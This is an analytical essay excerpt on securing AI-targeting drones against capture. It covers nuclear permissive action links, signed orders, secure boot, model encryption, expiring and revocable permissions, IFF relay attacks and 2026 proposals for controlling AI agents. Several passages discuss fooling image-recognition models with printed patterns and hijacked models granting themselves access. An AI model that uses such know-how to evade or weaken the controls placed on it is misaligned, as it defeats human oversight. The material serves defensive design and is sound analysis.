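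Software is at least as easy to obtain. A Lancet operator described an aid called "Ira" that guides the drone's final approach, and the Lancet's manufacturer sells civilian drones with software called IRRA for tasks such as inspecting pipelines and finding fires. Bondar concludes that the two are the same, which the similar names make likely but do not prove.

Training data is probably the hardest part to obtain. A model needs many pictures of the vehicles it must find, taken from the heights and angles the drone will see them from. An army that flies thousands of drones a month collects those pictures anyway, but an armed group with a few drones does not. A stolen model could therefore be worth more to such a group than to Russia.

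Capture still helps with copying the rest of a weapon. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service judges that Russia's Garpiya A1 attack drone is "highly likely" a reverse-engineered Iranian Shahed-136. Russia did not have to capture a Shahed, since Iran had supplied them and helped Russia manufacture them. The case shows how quickly a simple airframe can spread, but it is little evidence about AI. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* argues that the advantage increasingly lies in continuing to improve a weapon after it enters combat. An exact copy of a captured weapon may therefore already be out of date.

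### What a captor gains

The word "captured" covers several different kinds of loss. An enemy that recovers a pile of parts can learn what to buy, while one that obtains a secret key might be able to command drones that are still flying.

| What the captor gets | Best public example | What the evidence shows | For AI targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe and parts | Hornet, V2U | Confirmed by wreckage and lists of parts | Captors have recovered the computers that run it |
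| Design | Iranian drones based on the RQ-170 | Confirmed for the shape, not for the electronics | No public case of a copy made from a captured system |
| Keys and codes | Combat Tree | The United States exploited MiGs' identification signals; this did not give it command of the aircraft | No public case of captured keys used to command other drones |
| Trained model | V2U software; Kuzyakin's claim about the Hornet | Ukraine recovered some software; the Hornet claim is unproven | No public case of reuse |
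| Knowledge of how to deceive it | The Hornet's missed dives | Observers noticed weaknesses from outside | Deception designed with a stolen model is feared, but nobody has shown it in war |

A military can learn a weapon's limits from captured hardware alone. Ukraine captured an intact Shahed-3 with a 12-element satellite antenna built to resist jamming, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. Engineers can test their jammers against the captured antenna before the next attack.

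Turning a stolen model against its owner may be the least useful thing a captor can do with it, though people often fear this. The Hornet's software has presumably learned to find Russian vehicles. Russia would have to retrain it a good deal to find Ukrainian ones, even though both armies use some of the same Soviet designs. Russia would gain more by using the model to work out how to hide its own lorries.

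It is uncertain how much more damage attackers can do with a stolen model than without one. In the RAND tests on digital pictures, attackers without the model did nearly as much damage as those who had it. A stolen model might help more with physical disguises, because results varied widely between models.

### Why successes stay secret

A captor who finds a weakness has good reason to keep it secret, because an owner who learns of it can fix it. American commanders at first allowed the radar crews over Vietnam only to listen for the MiGs' replies, since sending queries might have revealed what the Americans knew. The owner may not know about the loss, or may not want to admit it. Journalists sometimes withhold information too. Shumlianskyi limited his article on the Hornet to Russian analyses and published reports to avoid telling Russia anything new.

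Public boasts, by contrast, tend to overstate success. Iran gained prestige by displaying the RQ-170 whether it had brought the drone down or simply found it, and Russian engineers gain from announcing that they have cracked an American computer. Public sources therefore probably overreport spectacular break-ins and underreport quiet, successful ones, so they can't be used to calculate how often capture leads to useful exploitation.

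The same bias helps explain why much is public about the chips in Russian drones and little about their trained models. Ukrainian officials want tighter export controls, and naming an American processor supports their case. If they had found a paint pattern that the V2U's software always overlooks, publishing it would only prompt Russia to retrain the model.

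## Technical means of restricting a weapon to friendly forces

American engineers were trying to make captured weapons useless more than sixty years before Russia dismantled a Hornet. Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied air bases in Europe, some already loaded on aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpit. At one German base, inspectors found that American control consisted of an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

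In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes in *When your security is too secure* (2025) that the order came mainly from worries about the host countries, and about Soviet-bloc troops overrunning a base before the Americans could use or remove the weapons. Many senior generals took the order as a sign that Kennedy distrusted them. They also feared that a lock might jam in a war. One argument that eventually persuaded them was that locks would let the United States spread the weapons across more bases, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without losing control of them.

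### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the correct code, according to the Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety*. The first versions were combination locks with three or four digits. Later versions take codes of up to twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

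Designers worried more about a thief wiring around the lock than guessing the code. They therefore put the lock deep inside the weapon and designed the weapon to become unusable if someone tampers with it, after which it has to go back to the factory. Some American weapons also have a system that automatically destroys critical components when it detects a break-in. Others let their crew disable them by command.

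A separate set of parts protects against accidents such as fires, lightning and plane crashes. A barrier surrounds the components that could set off the weapon. Signals can pass through it only by way of switches called strong links, which stay open until they receive a specific pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. Each weapon has two strong links. A person must supply the pattern for the first, and the weapon may not store it. The second responds to the motion of a real flight, so a stolen warhead kept on the ground would not arm. Weak links are parts that the weapon needs to produce a nuclear explosion. In a fire or crash, they fail before the strong links do, which disables the weapon.

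Strong links offer little defence against a thief, since the signal patterns that unlock them are usually not secret. Similarly, a drone's safety switch may reliably prevent an explosion in the launch crew's hands but still let anyone who picks up the drone arm it.

### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president orders it, and never otherwise. People who work on the weapons call this the "always/never rule". The two requirements conflict because every added lock could fail and block a genuine order.

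US standards require that, before a nuclear weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of a nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a military instruction whose measures include the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. No comparable public figure seems to exist for the chance that a skilled thief would defeat the lock.

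People who most want a weapon to work whenever it is needed may weaken its lock themselves. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, said that Strategic Air Command set the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because it feared that the real codes would not arrive in time. He said that crews confirmed this setting as part of their launch checklists until 1977. The US Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable a missile. Whichever account is right, a drone crew under fire would also be tempted to weaken the lock, for example by writing the code on the case.

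### Why drones are harder to lock

The United States can guard each nuclear warhead, screen everyone who touches it and send it back to a factory if its lock trips. An army that uses 10,000 Hornet drones in three months launches about 110 a day and can't do any of this for each one. A lock that cost as much as the drone's camera would also noticeably reduce the number the army could buy.

Permissive action links are also less suited to drones than to nuclear weapons because they protect a weapon mostly before its release, while it sits in a bunker or under a wing. An enemy usually captures a drone after launch, when its owner has already unlocked it and it has failed to explode. A drone that hunts launchers without a radio link also has to carry everything it needs to identify and attack them, whereas a nuclear weapon can leave out the secret that a person must supply.

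For many years the US Navy did not use permissive action links on its submarines, partly because a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio and hard to capture. A jammed drone is just as hard to reach by radio but much easier to capture, since a soldier can pick it up in a field.

Secret keys are also hard to manage when there are many drones. *TBRD* (2025), a proposal for drones that broadcast their identity, contrasts drones with navigation satellites, which are few and keep the same keys for years. Armies constantly buy, launch and lose drones. They have to issue keys to each new drone and should revoke the permissions of each lost one, using equipment that works near the front.

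### Signed orders

The first requirement is that a drone obey only its owner. A control station can attach a short code to each order, calculated from the order and a secret key:

code = f(secret key, drone number, order, message number, expiry time)

A message authentication code can protect the orders sent to a drone. The sender calculates the code from the order and a secret key shared with the drone, then sends it with the order. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the codes differ. An enemy who changes "return" to "attack" without the key would produce the wrong code.

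If many drones share a key, an enemy who extracts it from one can give orders to the rest. *Protocols*, a chapter of computer scientist Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, reports that Volkswagen made the same mistake by using fixed master keys for millions of cars at a time. A better system derives a different key for each device from a master key that never leaves the owner's building. Someone who extracts the key from one device can then imitate only that device.

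A digital signature is safer still, because the station signs orders with a private key and the drone checks them with a public key that cannot create signatures. A captor who read everything in the drone's memory would therefore be unable to forge an order. Signatures take more computing than shared-key codes, and *TBRD* warns that frequent signing burdens small drones. It proposes a less demanding method called TESLA, in which the sender reveals each key shortly after sending the messages it is used to check. This suits a drone announcing its identity better than an order to abort an attack, since the drone may hit the target while it waits for the key.

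An enemy could also record a genuine signed order to land and transmit it again the next day, when the code would still be correct. Engineers prevent this by giving each order a number that the drone will accept only once. Anderson describes an early South African electricity meter that checked only whether a payment code differed from the previous one, so customers could buy two codes and alternate between them forever. A drone that accepted only numbers higher than the last would prevent such reuse and would still work if jamming made it miss a few orders. But an enemy could record an order while blocking the drone from receiving it, then send it later, when the number would still look new. The expiry time in the formula limits this delay to a few seconds or minutes.

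None of this stops jamming. A signature can make a false order to stop useless, but it cannot get a real one through.

These methods work fairly well when people install them properly. The Pentagon announced in 2007 that login cards based on similar principles had cut intrusions into its networks by 46 per cent in a year. But between 2005 and 2015, according to Anderson, researchers or thieves broke all the main electronic car locks and immobilisers, usually because of short keys, weak ciphers or careless key management. Car makers made these mistakes even though they were protecting expensive products and had years to get the design right, so drone makers who change their designs every few weeks will probably make similar ones.

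### Secure start-up and encrypted models

Signed orders are useless if a captor can replace the software that checks them. With secure start-up, a small program fixed in the drone's processor checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, and that piece checks the next. If Russian engineers changed the list of targets in a captured Hornet protected this way, the drone would not start.

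An enemy who captures a drone could replace its computer. The motors, battery and airframe would work with the new one, and the parts are easy to buy. Secure start-up therefore protects the software much better than the drone as a whole. If an enemy steals the key that signs updates, the protection fails for every drone at once, because each would accept the enemy's software as its owner's.

Encryption is meant to keep an enemy who captures a drone from copying its targeting model. Y-Security's *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* recommends encrypting stored data, loading the most sensitive secrets just before the mission, and keeping them in working memory, which the drone clears after use. A drone that crashes and loses power would then hold an encrypted model and no key. This is the strongest protection against the kind of copying and testing that Dmitry Kuzyakin says his engineers did on the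 Hornet.

A drone that stores its model in encrypted form must still decrypt it to use it. If the drone lands softly with its battery connected, the key may still be in memory when the captor arrives. Mercury Systems' *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026) therefore recommends assuming that the enemy will capture the drone and adding functions that erase data quickly. Mercury sells secure military electronics, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the losses in Ukraine support it.

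The hard part is deciding when a drone should erase itself. Because it cannot directly detect that an enemy soldier is holding it, it has to rely on signs such as an open case, a long period without movement, or the end of its permitted flight time. If the rule is too sensitive, the army will erase its own drones, since a rough landing on the owner's side might open the case and a drone waiting in ambush beside a road might stay still for a long time. But if the drone waits for several signs of capture, a careful captor may avoid producing them. A fixed time is the simplest trigger, although it leaves the captor whatever time remains before the drone erases itself.

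### Permissions that expire

A permission can be limited to one drone, one task, one area and one hour. The main rule in *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, is that officials would authorise a particular robot for a type of task at a particular site, so the same machine could have more freedom in a closed warehouse than in a care home. Similarly, a loitering munition could be permitted to attack launchers in a closed military area but only to film them near a town.

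Permission that expires is especially useful for weapons out of contact because nobody has to send a message to disable them. If a drone's permission lasts two hours and the captor needs a day to get the drone to a workshop, its computer will no longer arm it when it arrives. The drone needs a clock that the captor can't turn back, and it should stay locked if that clock has lost power. As a result, a drone whose clock battery dies in the owner's store will not fly until someone renews its permission.

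Limits on where a drone can operate are weaker, because an enemy can spoof its position. A permission that requires both the right time and the right place at least limits how many attempts the enemy can make.

Software can also reduce a drone's permissions during a flight. Suppose a drone loses its radio link and satellite position, its software correctly withdraws permission to attack, and the link then returns for a second. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, warns that if full permission returns at once, an enemy can choose when the drone may fire by turning a jammer on and off. He proposes that drones lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly, after a sustained period of good data, independent confirmation or a new decision by the operator. The restored permission would apply only to the evidence it was based on, so a drone that switched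 to another target would have to qualify again.

One objection is that an enemy could protect its launchers by jamming continuously. Oktenli replies that the drone should keep any permissions the jamming has not undermined, such as flying, following a target or returning home, and that it might still be allowed to attack some types of target if several of its sensors agree. This reduces the benefit of jamming but doesn't remove it, because a drone that follows a launcher without attacking doesn't stop it from firing.

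Slow recovery can even reduce the amount of jamming an enemy needs. If a drone needs ten seconds of clean data before it may attack, a one-second burst every nine seconds would hold it back indefinitely. The right delay depends on the weapon, as Oktenli accepts. Near civilians, a long delay is probably worth the missed launchers, while a gun defending a ship may have less than ten seconds in total to respond. He wants testers to record what a weapon has permission to do throughout an electronic attack, as well as whether it recognises the target. That would be a useful test, but he reports no results from one.

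### Revocation

Revocation cancels a permission before it expires. Unlike a Starlink terminal, a captured drone with its radio off can't receive the revocation, but its owner can send it to other friendly systems. Other drones would then reject the captured drone's messages, and air defences would no longer treat its identity as friendly.

Cancelling a stolen drone's identity requires knowing which drone is missing and telling every unit. An air-defense battery that has lost its connection may keep accepting the stolen identity for hours. If it instead rejects every identity it can't check, jamming its link will make all friendly drones look suspicious. Permissions that expire quickly reduce this problem, because each battery only needs to know about stolen identities whose permissions are still valid.

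Authority is harder to revoke once it has been passed on. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that software may use one permission to create another, or to start a job that never checks the first permission again. Cancelling the first permission may then not cancel the second or stop the job. Ukraine's "mothership" drone, which releases two smaller drones, could have the same problem. If a commander withdrew the mothership's permission after it had released the smaller drones, they might continue their attack. A safer design would give them permissions that can't outlast or exceed the mothership's, and would count an attack as cancelled only after every drone had confirmed the cancellation or reached its time limit.

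### Friend or foe

Identification friend or foe (IFF) relies on similar cryptography. A radar operator's equipment sends an aircraft a new random number. The aircraft's transponder encrypts the number with a secret key and sends back the result, which the operator's equipment checks. An enemy without the key can't calculate the correct reply, and can't reuse a recorded one because the number has changed.

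The aircraft also has to check that the query comes from a friendly force. In January 1944 the Allies learned from decoded messages that German forces were querying British and American bombers' transponders and tracking the replies at twice the normal range of radar. The later American system, Mark XII, added encrypted queries, and its transponders ignore invalid ones. An enemy might still record a valid query and repeat it to make aircraft reveal themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, explains in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993) that Mark XII's planned successor would have changed codes about once a second, making a recording useless almost immediately. This would have required thousands of platforms to keep their clocks synchronised.

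An enemy without the key to an identification system may still be able to pass its checks by relaying each challenge to a friendly aircraft and sending back the reply. A South African officer told Anderson that Cuban MiGs entered Namibia in the 1980s by relaying South African challenges to batteries in Angola, which sent them to a South African bomber and passed its correct replies back. A former officer in the country's communications security agency disputed this, saying that the equipment did not use cryptography then and was always off over enemy territory. The attack is sound in principle, whether or not this one happened. A correct reply within 20 milliseconds shows only that someone with the key is within about 3,000 kilometres. Measuring the delay more precisely makes relays harder because the detour takes time, and including the aircraft's own identity in the reply helps to expose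 a reply relayed from another aircraft.

Mode 5, the current encrypted version of identification friend or foe (IFF), is part of the identification process on Patriot batteries and Aegis ships, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. Stronger encryption makes it less likely that an enemy will pass as a friend, but it helps much less when friendly forces fail to answer.

An aircraft may be silent because its transponder has lost power, as probably happened to the Tornado in 2003, because it has the wrong codes, or because an enemy is jamming the signal. The pilot may also have turned it off, as several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment they did on entering enemy airspace in Vietnam, for fear of giving away their position. Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) quotes an expert saying that pilots need both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile"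 before they attack.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 aircraft cross an area, 950 friendly and 50 hostile. If 4 per cent of the friendly aircraft fail to reply to an identification query and no hostile aircraft can reply, 38 friendly and 50 hostile aircraft will be silent, so 43 per cent of the silent aircraft are friendly. If only 10 of the 1,000 are hostile, about 80 per cent of the silent aircraft are friendly. Silence is therefore weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when an army controls the sky, which is also when it can most safely wait and check again.

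Many people and vehicles, including farmers' lorries, wounded soldiers and most medics, have no military transponder, so a weapon that treats silence as hostile could attack them. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, suggest reversing this assumption. Hospitals would transmit authenticated signals that weapons must respect. Manufacturers would also fit every portable weapon with a radio tag, and an attacking system would treat people without a tag as protected. This would protect civilians better, but soldiers would have a strong incentive to remove their tags. Hinck and colleagues accept that the scheme depends on all nations taking part.

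Both sides in Ukraine are now fitting small drones with friend-or-foe identification. Ukraine's UA DroneID dates from 2023, according to the Odessa Journal's *'Aerorozvidka' and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*. Dev.ua reports that the head of Aerorozvidka, one of its developers, told journalists that it had worked in combat with strike drones and is connected to the military's DELTA system. Russia's state arms company Rostec has been testing an identifier that weighs less than 90 grams, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia integrates friend or foe recognition into battlefield drones*. The developers of the two systems don't seem to have published how many friendly drones the systems saved or how often they failed to respond.

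Cost could limit both systems. The Pentagon cancelled the successor to Mark XII in 1990, partly because it would have been too expensive to put on every vehicle. If only half of an army's drones can reply, its gunners will either learn to ignore a missing reply or shoot down the friendly drones that can't send one.

### When a lock is worth having

In a hypothetical example of the always/never problem, an army flies 1,000 drone sorties and the enemy captures 30 drones intact. Without a lock, the enemy reuses half of them, or 15. With a lock, it reuses 5 per cent, or 1.5 on average, so the lock prevents 13.5 reuses. But the lock also wrongly disables 2 per cent of legitimate sorties, or 20.

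The lock is worth having if:

captures × fall in reuse rate × harm of one reuse > sorties × failure rate × value of one sortie

Here, 13.5 times the harm of a reuse must exceed 20 times the value of an average sortie, so the harm of one reuse must be more than about 1.5 times the value of one sortie. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Reuses prevented | Sorties lost | How harmful a reuse must be, compared with the value of a sortie |
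|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 13.5 | 20 | 1.5 times |
| The enemy captures only 5 drones | 2.25 | 20 | 8.9 times |
| Captors replace the computer, so the lock only cuts reuse to 30% | 6 | 20 | 3.3 times |
| A better lock disables 0.5% of sorties | 13.5 | 5 | 0.4 times |

If a captured drone gives the enemy one more ordinary attack, the harm is probably close to the value of one sortie, and the original lock is not worth having. Some protection is worth having if the drone still identifies itself as friendly and can fly past its owner's air defences to a headquarters. The army might provide that protection more easily by letting the drone's identification key expire and leaving the rest unlocked.

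The lock's price also reduces the number of drones an army can buy. If each drone costs $1,000 and the lock adds $50, the money that would have bought 1,000 drones buys 952, and about 19 of those fail because of the lock. The army loses 67 sorties in all, so the lock is worthwhile only if each reuse by the enemy would be at least about five times as harmful as a sortie is valuable.

An average failure rate of 2 per cent can also be disastrous if the failures happen together. The lock might stop 20 drones scattered over several months, or it might stop every drone on one day in fifty because someone forgot to renew a certificate. An enemy who learned how to trigger the lock could choose when the drones failed. Such a lock is especially unsuitable for interceptors that defend a city, since each failed sortie may let an attacking drone through and few interceptors land intact behind enemy lines.

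The calculation covers only reuse, but encrypting the model could be worthwhile even if the lock isn't, because one readable copy might help the enemy hide from every drone of that type. No army appears to have published real values for any of these rates. An army could measure the failure rate in ordinary training flights and estimate the rest by asking its own engineers to try to make locked drones fly again.

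### Insiders and stolen keys

Locks do little to stop misuse by people who are allowed to open them. Nuclear weapons rules therefore require at least two people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to recognise if the other does something wrong. The Pentagon also investigates these people's backgrounds, checks their medical fitness and keeps reassessing them.

A drone team of two or three people in a cellar can't follow a two-person rule for every flight. An army could instead require two officers to approve decisions where a mistake would do more damage, such as new software, a new list of targets or a large batch of permissions. A single pilot could still launch a drone within those limits. A corrupt pilot could then misuse a few drones for a few hours, but could not change the whole fleet.

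*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design for AI agents that act on a user's behalf in software. The design keeps keys inside secure hardware that does not export them, and a named person approves each high-risk action, possibly on a separate device. If a drone unit used this design, malware on the pilot's tablet could not copy the key and send it to Russia, but it could still try to trick the pilot into approving the wrong action. Someone who captured the pilot, the tablet and the approval device could also force the pilot to approve actions until headquarters found out.

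A captured control station can be worse than a captured drone because the station can create new orders, while the drone needs only the public half of a signing key, which is used to verify them. Giving stations permissions that expire quickly unless headquarters renews them would help, but a unit that lost contact with headquarters for too long would have to stop its attacks.

### Allies and suppliers

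Allies need enough access to fight together, including identification codes like those missing from the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Giving every ally the same key would prevent such gaps, but a leak from any one army would expose them all. Separate keys for each country limit the damage from a leak, but each weapon has to recognise more keys and officials must keep the lists up to date.

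The Office of Technology Assessment noted that if an enemy knew which features software used to tell aircraft apart, it could disguise those features, so the United States could not give the software to every ally. The office suggested sharing the identifications over a network instead. An ally would then know which aircraft were friendly without knowing how the system worked, but only while the network was running and the United States let the ally connect.

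The ally also has to trust whoever built the lock. When the United States considered offering Pakistan technology such as permissive action links, Pakistani officials worried that it would contain a hidden off-switch. After 1991, Ukraine had physical possession of a large Soviet nuclear arsenal but, as Russia intended, depended on codes and command systems that Russia controlled to use it.

Expiring permissions give a commercial supplier the same power. If the manufacturer's server renews each drone's permission every day, the manufacturer can ground the fleet by letting the permissions expire. Renewals might stop because of a contract dispute (the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic makes one easy to imagine), a government order, a bankruptcy or a cyber-attack. An army can avoid this by holding the main keys and running the server itself, but the supplier would then have no technical way to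 stop uses that its contract forbids. Only one of them can have the final say, so they should agree on who controls renewal before the first drone is delivered.

### The 2026 proposals

Several proposals from 2026, mostly for software agents and robots, would combine these measures into one system. Their best shared idea is that something other than the AI should decide what the AI is permitted to do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which analyses security in groups of AI agents, argues that separate infrastructure must make that decision: "If the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." A printed pattern, for example, might fool a drone's image-recognition software into labelling a bus as a launcher. A separate component that checks the time, area and number of strikes would not use the image, so it could still block an attack outside those limits.

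*LAP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that run laboratory instruments, has the most precise rule for approvals. It ties a person's signed approval to one exact action. The approval expires, and the instrument will accept it only once. Applied to weapons, this rule would stop software from using an officer's approval of a strike on one lorry to strike the next five. It suits remote approval well but would work poorly for a drone that flies without a communications link, because no one can describe the exact lorry before the drone has found it.

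The broadest proposal, an architecture by Blycha and colleagues, explicitly covers autonomous weapons. A register would link each AI system to a responsible person or organisation, and that link and its permissions would be revocable. The register could help investigators find out whose drone hit a village. In wartime it would also be a valuable target, since it would list a country's weapons and their commanders. An enemy who could change entries might disable the weapons or claim them.

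| Proposal | Original purpose | What remains untested for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Authenticator* | Software agents | Whether keys stay protected when an enemy holds the hardware |
| *Authorization Revocation* | Software agents | Confirming cancellation when drones can't reply |
| *Delegation Without Trust* | Groups of software agents | A separate permission check on a small, cheap drone |
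| *LAP* | Laboratory instruments | Approvals for targets that nobody has yet seen |
| *ARC* | Robots at known sites | Permission tied to a place when satellite signals are false |
| Oktenli's recovery rule | Autonomous weapons | All of it; he offers an argument without a trial |
| Blycha and colleagues' register | AI systems in general, including weapons | Resistance to attack and performance in use |

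The individual techniques are much better established than the systems that combine them. Banks, phones and cars have used digital signatures, secure start-up and one-time numbers for years. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical validation among their open questions, and treat defence use as a limit of the design. In public trials, no one appears to have fitted any of these systems to a weapon, jammed it, and then had a skilled team try to break it.

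### Authorised orders and careful ones

Current security protocols can show that an AI system had technical permission to act. Blycha and colleagues stress that the protocols cannot show whether anyone had the legal authority to give that permission. An attack can be unlawful even when the person who authorized it had that authority. Perfect command security would not have prevented the attack on Flight 655 or, on the evidence so far, the one on the school in Minab.

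After a strike, a signed order can show which key approved it, when, and within what limits, which makes it harder for those involved to blame someone else. The order identifies a person only if people don't share keys or leave control stations logged in. It also can't show that the officer who approved the strike understood what the software was likely to get wrong, an understanding that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require for meaningful control.

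Strict locks on a weapon can also prevent friendly soldiers from stopping an attack that would kill civilians. For example, a soldier near the target might see a school bus pull up beside the launcher when only the drone's pilot has the key to call off the attack. An army could let many more people send an order to stop than an order to attack. An enemy who stole a stop key could protect its launchers by stopping drones, but could not turn the drones on their owner. For weapons that may kill civilians, that is usually a better risk than leaving nearby soldiers unable to stop an attack.

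Engineers could also build some legal limits into the permissions, such as a list of hospitals and schools that no ordinary order can override. The drone would reject an authorised but careless order to attack one of them. The list would need to be checked as regularly as any other target data. If it had still recorded the school in Minab as part of a military compound, the drone would have accepted an order to attack it.
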